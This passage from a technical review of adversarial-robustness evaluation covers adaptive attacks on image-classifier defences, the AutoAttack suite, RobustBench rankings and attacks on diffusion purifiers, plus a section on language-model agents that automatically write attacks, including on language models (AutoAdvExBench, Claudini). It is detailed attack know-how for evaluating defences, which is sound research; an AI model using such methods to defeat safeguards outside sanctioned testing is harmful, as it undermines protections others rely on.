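Anyone who copies this attack has to choose between comparing losses and averaging gradients. Tramèr and colleagues call it a black-box attack and had planned to compare losses, but the formula they print averages gradients. Suppose the loss falls with a slope of −1 but jumps up by 0.03 every 0.01. The average gradient is then −1. Over a distance of 0.1, however, the loss rises by ten jumps of 0.03 and falls by 0.1, so its true slope is +2. Comparing losses detects the jumps that averaging gradients misses. Averaging gradients can still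 help if the loss slopes the right way between jumps, as in the later attack on this defence by Pintor and colleagues.

### Case two: The Odds are Odd

The Odds are Odd relies on the idea that noise affects adversarial examples more than real images. The detector compares how far the predicted class leads each other class with and without noise:

statistic = lead on the input − average lead on noisy copies of the input

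The detector measures how far the predicted class's lead over each other class falls when noise is added, and rejects the image if this statistic is too high for any class. Suppose the limit is 2. A real image might have a lead of 5 that falls to 4 under noise, giving a statistic of 1. PGD pushes the lead as high as it can, perhaps to 20, and if noise reduces it to 8, the statistic is 12. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change stops with a lead of perhaps 0.1. If noise turns this into a deficit of 3, the statistic is 3.1, so the detector catches this attack as well as PGD.

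The designers also combined PGD with EOT, which made the label withstand noise but left the lead abnormally high. Few of these attacks succeeded.

Tramèr and colleagues aimed for a normal lead. They picked a real image xₜ from another class and ran PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

where z is the list of logits. This is called logit matching. It fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacks with one type of noise and 10% with ten. They then used EOT to match the logits on noisy copies as well, and the detector caught none. It had therefore become more likely to reject a real image than an attack.

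The attack used EOT, as the designers' own attack did, but with a suitable loss. Logit matching also works against other detectors, because any statistic computed from matched logits looks normal. It is less promising against an adversarially trained classifier, whose logits are hard to match within a small perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the detector would work with such a classifier.

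### When a defence weakens adversarial training

Designers often combine their defence with adversarial training and report higher accuracy under attack than either achieves alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training by itself. With adversarial training alone, the ResNet-18 used in both k-Winners-Take-All and ME-Net keeps over 40% accuracy under attack. Adding ME-Net lowered this to 32%, and adding k-Winners-Take-All lowered it to 0.16%. Adding Mixup inference to an adversarially trained network made little difference, raising accuracy from 42.5% to 43.9%.

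The most likely cause is a weak training attack, as with thermometer encoding. A defence that obstructs attackers also obstructs the attack used in training. ME-Net's designers, for example, trained with BPDA but averaged over too few of the random pixel choices. Training with a stronger attack may be impractical. For example, seven steps of the attack on k-Winners-Take-All would require 140,000 evaluations of the network for every image in every batch.

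A fair test of such a combination includes the same network with adversarial training alone, under the strongest attack found for each.

### A checklist for judging an evaluation

Carlini and colleagues included each item in the 2019 guidelines because they knew of several broken defences whose flaws it would have exposed. They warn against following the list mechanically, and note that even the defence of Mądry and colleagues does not satisfy all of it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, still blame weak evaluations for slow progress on small perturbations. The checks below add to the tests for misleading gradients.

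- **Knowledge of the defence.** The main result should come from an attacker who knows the defence. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), JPEG compression left 40.0% accuracy on web-shop pages against an attacker unaware of it, and 8.3% against one who knew.
- **Variety.** Include at least one attack without gradients, one that uses only the label, and a transfer attack from a very similar model. Several versions of PGD count as one attack.
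- **Starting points.** Try at least ten random starts, and check whether targeting each wrong class works better than an untargeted attack.
- **A working attack.** Run any new attack on a defence that others have already broken. If it fails there too, the attack is faulty.
- **Removing parts.** Take out the protective components and attack what is left. If the remaining model still seems robust, something else is obstructing the attack.
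- **Worst case for each image.** Count an image as safe only if it survives every attack. If two attacks each fool 40 of 100 images, with no overlap, each leaves 60% accuracy but robust accuracy is 20%.
- **Honest comparisons.** Quote earlier defences at the lowest accuracy anyone has since found, even if their designers claimed more.
- **False alarms.** For a detector, show how many clean images it rejects at different thresholds.
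- **Wider claims.** If the designers claim general robustness, try rotations, shifts and random noise that the network did not train on.
- **Code and weights.** Publish both, with all attack settings and a single command that runs the full defence on an image.

### Whether adaptive attacks can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool could comprehensively evaluate a defence. They argued that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. For example, AutoAttack, a fixed suite of standard attacks, only partly succeeded against two defences that the researchers broke completely.

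This argument applies to a fixed program. It does not rule out a system that reads each defence and writes a new attack for it, which used to be a person's job. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes the best method against most image defences as a human writing attack code and then running it. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could take over the writing. An agent (a language model that can run programs and react to the results) gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the budget. These were the success rates in July 2025:

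| Agent | Textbook-style defences | Real defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

In the preprint by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), the 51 real defences are researchers' own code from 46 papers. The 24 textbook-style ones come from a self-study course, whose authors rewrote published defences to be easy to analyse. An attack succeeds if it cuts a defence's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy.

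The preprint's agent worked in four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got 31 of the 51 real defences running, made 22 differentiable, completed a one-step FGSM attack on 13 and extended the attack to PGD for 11. In half of its 40 failures, it could not get the defence to run. No model in the preprint broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version lacks. Much of the difficulty was in handling untidy research code, though obfuscated gradients also stopped some attacks.

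The scores may overstate the models' ability to design attacks, because some of the defences already had published attacks that the models may have seen in training, though giving a model the attack paper did not help much. A score of 100% may also be impossible. The best attack on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues leaves 44.0% accuracy, slightly more than half of the network's 87.3% clean accuracy, so the attack would count as a failure.

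Even so, agents were already breaking more than a third of real defences in mid-2025, so the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated is too strong. Newer models probably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly invented, tested and improved attacks on language models, eventually outperforming more than 30 existing methods. *Claudini* proposes such automated search as the minimum test for any defence. This is already affordable for image defences, since the preprint's agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in early 2025. An agent that breaks a defence refutes its claim to be robust, but a person still needs to read the code if the agent fails.

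## Standard attack suites and public rankings

Attacks written for one defence are slow to develop, and their results depend on who writes them, so robust accuracies from different papers are hard to compare. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore assembled AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks with no settings to adjust. They recommended it as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls AutoAttack the standard tool of the field's reference benchmark.

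### The four attacks

AutoAttack runs the following attacks in order, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to turn into adversarial examples.

1. **Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.** This is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
2. **Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss.** It targets, one at a time, the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes.
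3. **FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and also targets nine classes.
4. **Square Attack.** This attack makes random changes in square patches of the image, using only the network's output scores, and stops after 5,000 queries.

Each run of the gradient-based attacks takes 100 steps.

### How the step size adapts

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and the best value differs from one network to another. Croce and Hein found that with most fixed step sizes the loss levelled off after a few steps, so running PGD for longer added little.

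Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole perturbation budget, and reviews its progress at set points. In a 100-step run these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size at a review if either of these is true:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last review, and the highest loss found has not improved since.

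Auto-PGD halves its step size when too few recent steps have raised the loss, then continues from the image with the highest loss so far. With a budget of 8/255, the first step size is 16/255. If 18 of the first 22 steps raise the loss (82%), the step size stays the same. If only 12 of the next 19 do (63%), it drops to 8/255. Auto-PGD can therefore search widely within the budget at first, then more closely around the best image it has found.

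Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of fixed-step PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat all six on 32 models. The best fixed-step version differed from model to model. Most of the exceptions were models with masked gradients, where a constant step of 2ε did best, probably because it works like a random search.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

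Defensive distillation had stopped attacks by making the logits so large that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounded to zero. Carlini and Wagner's loss avoids the softmax, but its value still grows with the logits, so Croce and Hein argue that extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Their DLR loss divides one difference between logits by another:

DLR = −(true class's logit − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

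If the logits are 10, 8 and 5, and the first belongs to the true class, the DLR loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4. Multiplying all the logits by 100, or adding 50 to each, does not change the loss. It reaches zero when the largest wrong-class logit equals the true-class logit, and becomes positive when the wrong-class logit is larger.

The targeted version replaces the largest other logit with the target's logit. It also replaces the third-largest logit with the average of the third and fourth, because otherwise the loss would be stuck at −1 whenever the target ranked third.

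One network from the 2019 paper "Controlling Neural Level Sets" had 81.30% clean accuracy. Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to 79.67% with the cross-entropy loss and 41.16% with the DLR loss. Croce and Hein kept the cross-entropy loss in the suite because it worked best against randomised defences.

### Why one attack uses no gradient

A better loss does not help if the network's output changes abruptly. One k-Winners-Take-All network had a claimed robust accuracy of 52.4%. The better of the two Auto-PGD attacks reduced accuracy to 32.34%, while FAB did not fool the network on any image. Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to 20.44%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%. Square Attack was also the strongest of the four on MNIST.

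*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that obfuscated gradients are unlikely to inflate its results because the suite includes Square Attack. This is reasonable for severe obfuscation, but mild obfuscation can go unnoticed. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack alone leaves 53.10% accuracy, while Auto-PGD leaves 44.28%. A defence could therefore weaken gradient attacks by several percentage points without Square Attack outperforming them.

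### The retest of older models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models and got a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, whose designers had run a version of PGD with 180 restarts, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one. Croce and Hein also tested randomised defences, averaging 20 gradients per step, and got a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for every one.

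The table gives a selection of the CIFAR-10 results. The budget is 8/255, or 0.031 for TRADES.

| Model | Published | AutoAttack | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues, 2017) | 47.04% | 44.04% | 3.0 |
| PGD training with early stopping (Rice and colleagues) | 58% | 53.42% | 4.6 |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% | 3.4 |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 59.53% | 3.0 |
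| Feature-scattering adversarial training | 60.6% | 36.64% | 24.0 |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 36.45% | 32.3 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 26.93% | 40.0 |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss with adversarial training | 55.0% | 43.48% | 11.5 |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss alone | 31.4% | 0.00% | 31.4 |
| Restricted hidden space | 32.32% | 0.28% | 32.0 |

Models trained much as Mądry and colleagues had recommended lost less than six percentage points of accuracy. Without tuning, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of their own network to 44.04%, only 0.04 points above the lowest result on the public challenge leaderboard. Most defences without adversarial training fell to almost zero. One exception, a network trained with a penalty on the curvature of its loss surface, fell from 41.4% to 38.50%.

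Some variants of adversarial training did very badly. Networks trained with feature-scattering, interpolation and bilateral methods had mostly learned to resist attacks that maximise the cross-entropy loss. For example, interpolation training kept 71.40% accuracy against Auto-PGD with that loss, but 37.54% with the DLR loss. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that TRADES, an established method, also sometimes masks gradients, and advises against trusting it as a baseline unless the defender corrects for this.

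Published figures were a poor guide to which model was more robust. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, seven had higher published robustness figures than the network of Mądry and colleagues but proved less robust in the tests.

### RobustBench and its entry rules

The RobustBench ranking grew out of this retest. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, explain that designers submit a public paper and their model's weights, and the organisers run AutoAttack themselves. A model must meet three conditions:

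- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
- It gives the same output every time for the same image.
- It does not run an optimisation loop when classifying an image.

These conditions correspond closely to the three types of obfuscated gradients. They would have excluded six of the seven defences that Athalye and colleagues broke or weakened in 2018; the seventh, LID, was a detector. Croce and colleagues argue that no standard attack works reliably on such defences. BPDA needs a stand-in chosen for each defence, EOT is sometimes too weak, and differentiating through a long loop can take too much computation. For a randomised model, even the definition of robust accuracy changes, because the model can label the same image differently from one run to the next.

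The rules may favour adversarial training, which always complies with them because it changes only a network's weights. Croce and colleagues acknowledge a "potential bias" and promise to relax the rules if reliable standard tests appear. But the rules do not fully explain the success of adversarial training, because other deterministic defences can also enter, and several have, with robust accuracies of 1.35%, 0.28% and 0.00%. The ranking cannot be used to compare adversarial training with randomised defences or defences that process the input in a loop.

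### How to read the table: MeanSparse

RobustBench lists two robust accuracies for each model, one under AutoAttack and one under the strongest reported evaluation. It ranks models by the second, which matters for MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after adversarial training.

MeanSparse removes small variations in the network's inner values. If a value averages 2 and the threshold is 0.5, anything between 1.5 and 2.5 becomes 2. This may remove part of a perturbation, but it also makes the derivative zero throughout that range. The network as a whole still has usable gradients, so it meets the ranking's entry conditions. An attacker can bypass the zero derivative with BPDA.

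| Dataset and base network | Base network | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, Auto-PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to make all three networks more robust, and would have ranked first on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Under BPDA, all three modified networks were less robust than the originals. Two of the differences are small (0.61 points is 61 images out of 10,000), so the safest conclusion is that MeanSparse gives no measurable benefit.

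AutoAttack has a warning for misleading gradients, but it did not flag MeanSparse. The warning appears if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues added it because of the k-Winners-Take-All network, whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when they restarted Square Attack 30 times.

The warning did flag a defence that adds a differential-equation layer to an adversarially trained base network. AutoAttack left this model with 71.28% accuracy. Also testing it on adversarial examples made for the base network lowered its accuracy to 64.20%, below the base network's 66.56%. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) also found that RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, was more effective than AutoAttack against this defence.

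If both columns show the same figure, it may only mean that nobody has reported a stronger attack. This is a small concern for an ordinary adversarially trained network but a larger one for a model with an added component. The column for extra data can also mislead, because RobustBench does not count synthetic images. Its leading model is listed as using no extra data, although its designers trained it on 300 million synthetic images.

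### The ranking in April 2026

These were the top ten CIFAR-10 models for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 on 2 April 2026.

| Rank | Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | MeanSparse added to WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8, 300 million synthetic images | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
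| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |
| 6 | MixedNUTS, an ensemble | 95.19% | 70.08% | 69.71% |
| 7 | MeanSparse added to RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| 8 | Adaptive smoothing, an ensemble | 95.23% | 68.06% | 68.06% |
| 9 | WideResNet-28-10 with a modified loss, 20 million synthetic images | 92.16% | 67.73% | 67.73% |
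| 10 | WideResNet-28-10, 20 million synthetic images | 92.44% | 67.31% | 67.31% |

The top ten models all depend on adversarial training. Six are adversarially trained networks, two add MeanSparse to such a network, and two are ensembles that combine such a network with a more accurate ordinary classifier. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues ranked 79th of 98 defended models, almost 30 points behind the leader. Croce and colleagues' software package had the same top ten in the same order in May 2026.

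### Criticism of relying on AutoAttack

AutoAttack can optimise for the wrong outcome. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines defences that add dummy classes to the network. If an attacked cat image lands in the dummy class for cats, the system still reports "cat". AutoAttack stops once any other class scores higher than the true one, so it pushes images into the dummy class, where the final answer is still right. The paper concludes that AutoAttack greatly overestimates the robustness of these defences. Tramèr and colleagues call this kind of loss inconsistent.

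Some attacks are stronger than AutoAttack. *Auto-ART* cites one that beat it on 16 of 20 defended models by correcting for losses in which one term's gradient dominates the other. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) treats the network as nearly linear to choose which wrong classes to target. It beat AutoAttack on several robust models and ran more than five times faster. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) proposes a single attack whose step size shrinks from 2ε to almost zero twice during each run.

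These improvements make little difference to the leading adversarially trained networks. MALT lowered the robust accuracy of two models in the CIFAR-100 ranking by 0.01 and 0.06 points. In the CIFAR-10 ranking, adding the MultiTargeted attack of Gowal and colleagues changed no result by more than 0.13 points. For one small CIFAR-10 network, the designers proved a robust accuracy of at least 32.24%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at most 0.4% of the test images.

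*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, uses FGSM and PGD as its main test because AutoAttack reduces nearly all ordinary models to below 10% accuracy. Such low scores make AutoAttack a poor way to rank ordinary models, but they are no reason to doubt its results. The paper also cites earlier complaints that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Easy detection is weak evidence about robustness, since attackers who knew about a detector have usually evaded it.

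Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, object that robust accuracy depends on the chosen attack, norm and test images, and that measuring it takes a lot of computing time. AutoAttack needed 5.4 hours for 1,000 images on one large model. Their proposed score measures how well the edges in an image line up with the edges in its gradient, and needs one gradient per image. Without calibration on robustness data, the score ranked an average of 83.72% of model pairs in the same order as PGD or AutoAttack, compared with about half for guessing.

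Wang and colleagues recommend the score as a first screening before a full attack. It cannot replace the attack, because they validated it against rankings from PGD and AutoAttack, and because a network can have image-like gradients without being robust. Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks, a defence from 2020, trained a classifier's gradients to resemble images, but AutoAttack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.26%.

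## Defences that clean or adapt the input at test time

Purification, the main rival to adversarial training since 2018, cleans each image before classifying it. RobustBench's entry rules exclude purification defences. Carlini and colleagues list purification as one of three common approaches to defence, alongside adversarial training and detection. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN were early examples. Newer purifiers use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps.

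### The case for purification

Adversarial training prepares a network for one kind of perturbation and usually lowers its accuracy on clean images. A purifier learns from ordinary images and does not depend on the classifier, so it can be added in front of an existing one without any retraining. Because it does not train on any particular attack, it might also stop unforeseen perturbations.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) made this case in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* with their method, DiffPure. The table shows their comparison on CIFAR-10. The attack in the last column moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

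| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞, budget 8/255 | ℓ2, budget 1 | Moved pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training on ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training on moved pixels | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

DiffPure had higher robust accuracy than each adversarially trained network, even on the attack that network had trained against. These accuracies depend on how strong the attacks were, and later tests lowered DiffPure's ℓ∞ result. Its advantage on clean images is more certain because measuring it requires no attack. On ImageNet, a transformer classifier behind DiffPure labelled 73.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 66.5% for an adversarially trained one.

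The main practical drawback of purification is the time it takes, which grows with the amount of noise it has to remove. Nie and colleagues considered DiffPure too slow for real-time use.

### How DiffPure works

During training, a diffusion model receives images mixed with varying amounts of random noise and learns to remove the noise. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. DiffPure starts from the input image instead:

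1. **Add noise.** Mix the image x with random noise up to a chosen time t\*, between 0 (no noise) and 1 (nothing but noise).
2. **Remove noise.** Run the diffusion model from t\* back to 0. On CIFAR-10 this takes 100 small steps, each of which also adds a little fresh noise.
3. **Classify** the result with an ordinary network.

The noisy image is

x(t\*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

where α falls from 1 towards 0 as t\* increases. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly used t\* = 0.1, which makes α about 0.90 with the usual noise schedule. Each pixel value shrinks to about 95% of its size and receives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1. A budget of 8/255 is only 0.063 on that scale, so the noise is typically about five times larger than the perturbation.

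Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise steadily brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. The noise also erases the object, so t\*, which sets the amount of noise, has to be large enough to mask the perturbation but small enough to keep the object recognisable. The proof concerns whole distributions, so it does not guarantee that the classifier will label any particular attacked image correctly.

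With a standard classifier, WideResNet-28-10, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, which was 5.4 percentage points more than the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. When the researchers removed the fresh noise from the denoising steps, clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.8%, but robust accuracy fell to 39.9%. They suggested that randomness makes the defence stronger, but it could also have made the attack weaker.

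### Why the gradient is hard to compute

DiffPure combines a long loop with randomness, two of the obstacles that Athalye and colleagues described in 2018. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failures against diffusion purifiers to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness.

Memory is a problem because each denoising step runs a large network, and ordinary differentiation stores the internal values from every step until the backward pass needs them. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 steps into 40 gigabytes of memory.

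BPDA avoids the problem by treating the purifier as the identity function, but this ignores the purifier's effect on the gradient. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a differential equation and recovers the gradient by solving another equation in the opposite direction. This needs little memory, but small numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate. Lee and Kim differentiated through what they call a surrogate process, which removes the same amount of noise in a few large denoising steps instead of many small ones.

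An attacker can also get the exact gradient by checkpointing. The program saves only the image after each step, then recomputes each step's internal values when the backward pass reaches that step. This adds about one extra run of the purifier.

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if the program repeats each step correctly. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found mistakes in earlier programs, including one where rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different step times from the forward pass. On a test image, the resulting error grew as large as the gradient itself by the usual 100 denoising steps. They also found that averaging the gradient over more random draws made it more stable up to about 64 draws, whereas earlier attacks had typically used 10 to 20.

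Such attacks take a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* reports that a successful attack on a purifier with just nine diffusion steps occupied two A100 processors for two days. Most tests of diffusion purifiers therefore use a few hundred images, which leaves an uncertainty of two or three percentage points.

### What better gradients left of the claim

The table compares three tests of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all with WideResNet-28-10. The last column gives the accuracy of an adversarially trained network of the same design.

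| Attack on DiffPure | Gradient | Draws per step | DiffPure | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (original test) | Adjoint method | 20 | 70.64% | 65.24% |
| PGD, 200 steps | Surrogate process | 20 | 46.84% | 66.01% |
| AutoAttack, 10 steps | Exact | 128 | 48.05% | 63.38% |

Lee and Kim ran the 200-step attack, and Kassis and colleagues ran the 10-step one. The 63.38% is Lee and Kim's AutoAttack result, because Kassis and colleagues did not retest the adversarially trained network. The two retests of DiffPure agree within sampling error, although the two groups computed the gradient in different ways.

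Lee and Kim's other results show how much the choice of attack matters. BPDA left DiffPure with 81% accuracy, and PGD with adjoint gradients left 74%. With surrogate gradients, AutoAttack left 64% and PGD left 47%. A designer could have honestly reported any of these figures. AutoAttack is a good standard test for adversarially trained networks, but here it missed adversarial examples that PGD found, so the measured accuracy was about 17 points higher.

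Other estimates mostly fall in the same range. *DiffAttack* reports 46.88%, and *ADBM* (2024) obtained between 41% and 46% using exact gradients and many draws. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also used checkpointing but obtained 62.11%. Kassis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in its gradients.

These attacks reduced DiffPure's accuracy but did not break the defence, which would mean removing nearly all the protection it added. An ordinary network keeps almost no accuracy at 8/255, so almost all of DiffPure's remaining accuracy comes from the defence. DiffPure had originally seemed more robust than adversarial training on the same architecture, but it is roughly 15 to 20 points less robust.

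Combining diffusion purification with adversarial training did not help either. When Lee and Kim put purification in front of a larger adversarially trained network, its robust accuracy fell from 69.0% to 58.2%, and to 53.0% with twice as many noising steps. Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination improved robustness, but they relied on adjoint gradients.

### Where purification did better

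DiffPure's accuracy under a small ℓ2 budget held up when it was tested with a stronger attack. At a budget of 0.5, Nie and colleagues had reported 78.6% accuracy, and Lee and Kim measured 79.5% with their stronger attack. Adversarially trained networks of similar size reached at most 78.8% under AutoAttack. The budget is less than a third of the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255, so DiffPure's noise has a much smaller perturbation to mask.

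Lee and Kim also designed a better purifier. It cleans each image eight times, adding little noise in the early rounds and more later, and combines ten runs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it kept 55.8% accuracy, nine points more than DiffPure but ten points less than adversarial training. On ImageNet at 4/255 it kept 42.2%, compared with 39.1% for the best adversarially trained network tested.

The ImageNet lead is weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10 result, because Lee and Kim attacked for only 20 steps instead of 200. Nie and colleagues had reported 44.4% robust accuracy for plain DiffPure on ImageNet with a WideResNet-50-2 classifier. Kassis and colleagues used a longer attack, with 100 steps and exact gradients, and reduced this to 29.7%, even when the defence took a majority vote over eight purifications. An adversarially trained version of the same classifier had scored 39.3% in Nie and colleagues'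 comparison.

Some changes to diffusion purification made it less robust. Guided purification (GDMP) steers the denoiser towards the original input so that the object does not change. It kept 75.6% accuracy against BPDA but 24.1% against surrogate gradients, compared with 38.4% without the guidance. Steering towards the input probably helps preserve the perturbation as well as the object.

MimicDiffusion goes further by starting from pure noise and using the input only as guidance. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.7% robust accuracy. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker must differentiate it, which standard software does not do by default. The original attack therefore had almost no useful gradient to follow. Kassis and colleagues corrected this and reduced accuracy to 25.8%, even with a majority vote.

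### One purification or several

A purifier that uses new randomness on each run can cause the classifier to label the same image differently. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that testing each image only once underestimates the risk when an attacker can submit the same image again.

Suppose an attacked image gets the wrong label after one purification in ten. A single test has a 90% chance of counting the image as safe. If the attacker submits it ten times, the chance that all ten answers are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A defender who purifies the image ten times and takes a majority vote will almost always get the right answer.

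Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure with a larger classifier, using 100 attack steps and ten purifications per step. Its accuracy was 17.2% when a single wrong answer among the ten at any step counted as a successful attack, and 39.5% when the answer was decided by majority vote. An adversarially trained network of the same design keeps about 66% accuracy under AutoAttack. It always gives the same answer for the same image, so resubmitting an image doesn't help the attacker.

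The 17.2% figure is relevant to a spam filter or another system that lets people try repeatedly. The majority vote is a fairer measure of what the purifier can do, but it multiplies the already large amount of computation by ten.

DiffPure is also vulnerable to some changes outside the usual budgets. Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which random noise does not easily hide. The attack has no fixed limit on each pixel, but it must stay within a limit on visual similarity. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with majority voting.

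The attack breaks DiffPure under that threat model and weakens the argument that purification protects against unforeseen perturbations. This result does not show that adversarial training would do better. When Kassis and colleagues combined DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier, the same attack reduced accuracy to 0.78%.

*TARO* (2026) proposes a newer diffusion purifier and reports that it stays substantially more robust than DiffPure under this smooth attack. The test used 64 images and 20 draws per step, whereas Kassis and colleagues used 128 draws on CIFAR-10. With only 64 images, sampling error alone can reach six percentage points. The result justifies testing TARO further, with more draws and an attack fitted to its purification steps.

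Diffusion purifiers for text have been tested even less. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) reports that no published adaptive attack has broken the two main ones, but it treats this as a gap in research, so the lack of a successful attack is little evidence that they are robust.

### Nine defences that adapt to each image

Diffusion purifiers belong to a wider group of adaptive test-time defences, which adjust the image or the network before classifying. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), Croce, Gowal and colleagues attacked nine of them on CIFAR-10. The budget was 8/255, except in the last row, where it was 2/255. "Base" means the same network without the adaptive part.

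| What the defence does | Running time | Reported | Retest | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a differential-equation layer | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Raises the loss for all classes together | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raises confidence in the predicted class | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Makes the image look clean to a detector | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Restores structure using altered copies of the image | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
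| Removes noise with a generative model | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Takes one learned step on the image | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Makes predictions on altered copies agree | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Corrects values inside the network | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |

The first five defences used a base network that was already robust. Four of them made it less robust and one had no effect, so the remaining robustness came from adversarial training. Of the other four defences, only the generative model added much protection. Lee and Kim later got almost the same result, 33.5%, for this model, which is a forerunner of DiffPure.

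The defence that raises confidence is a clear example of obfuscation. If the base network gives "dog" 60% and "cat" 40%, the defence alters the image until the network is much surer of "dog". This cannot correct a wrong prediction, because the class with the highest score stays the same. But it flattens the loss, which weakens attacks that use gradients or scores. Croce and colleagues measured 66.6% accuracy both with and without the defence under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted labels. Adversarial examples prepared on the base network lowered both accuracies to 63.7%.

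Several designers had tested their defences by running AutoAttack on the base network and then giving the resulting images to the full defence. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails. It fails on most images when the base network is robust, so most of the "attacked" images in these tests were clean. With the differential-equation layer, accuracy was 60.9% on the images AutoAttack returned. Accuracy fell to 52.2% when Croce and colleagues instead used perturbed images with a high loss, including those that had not fooled the base network.

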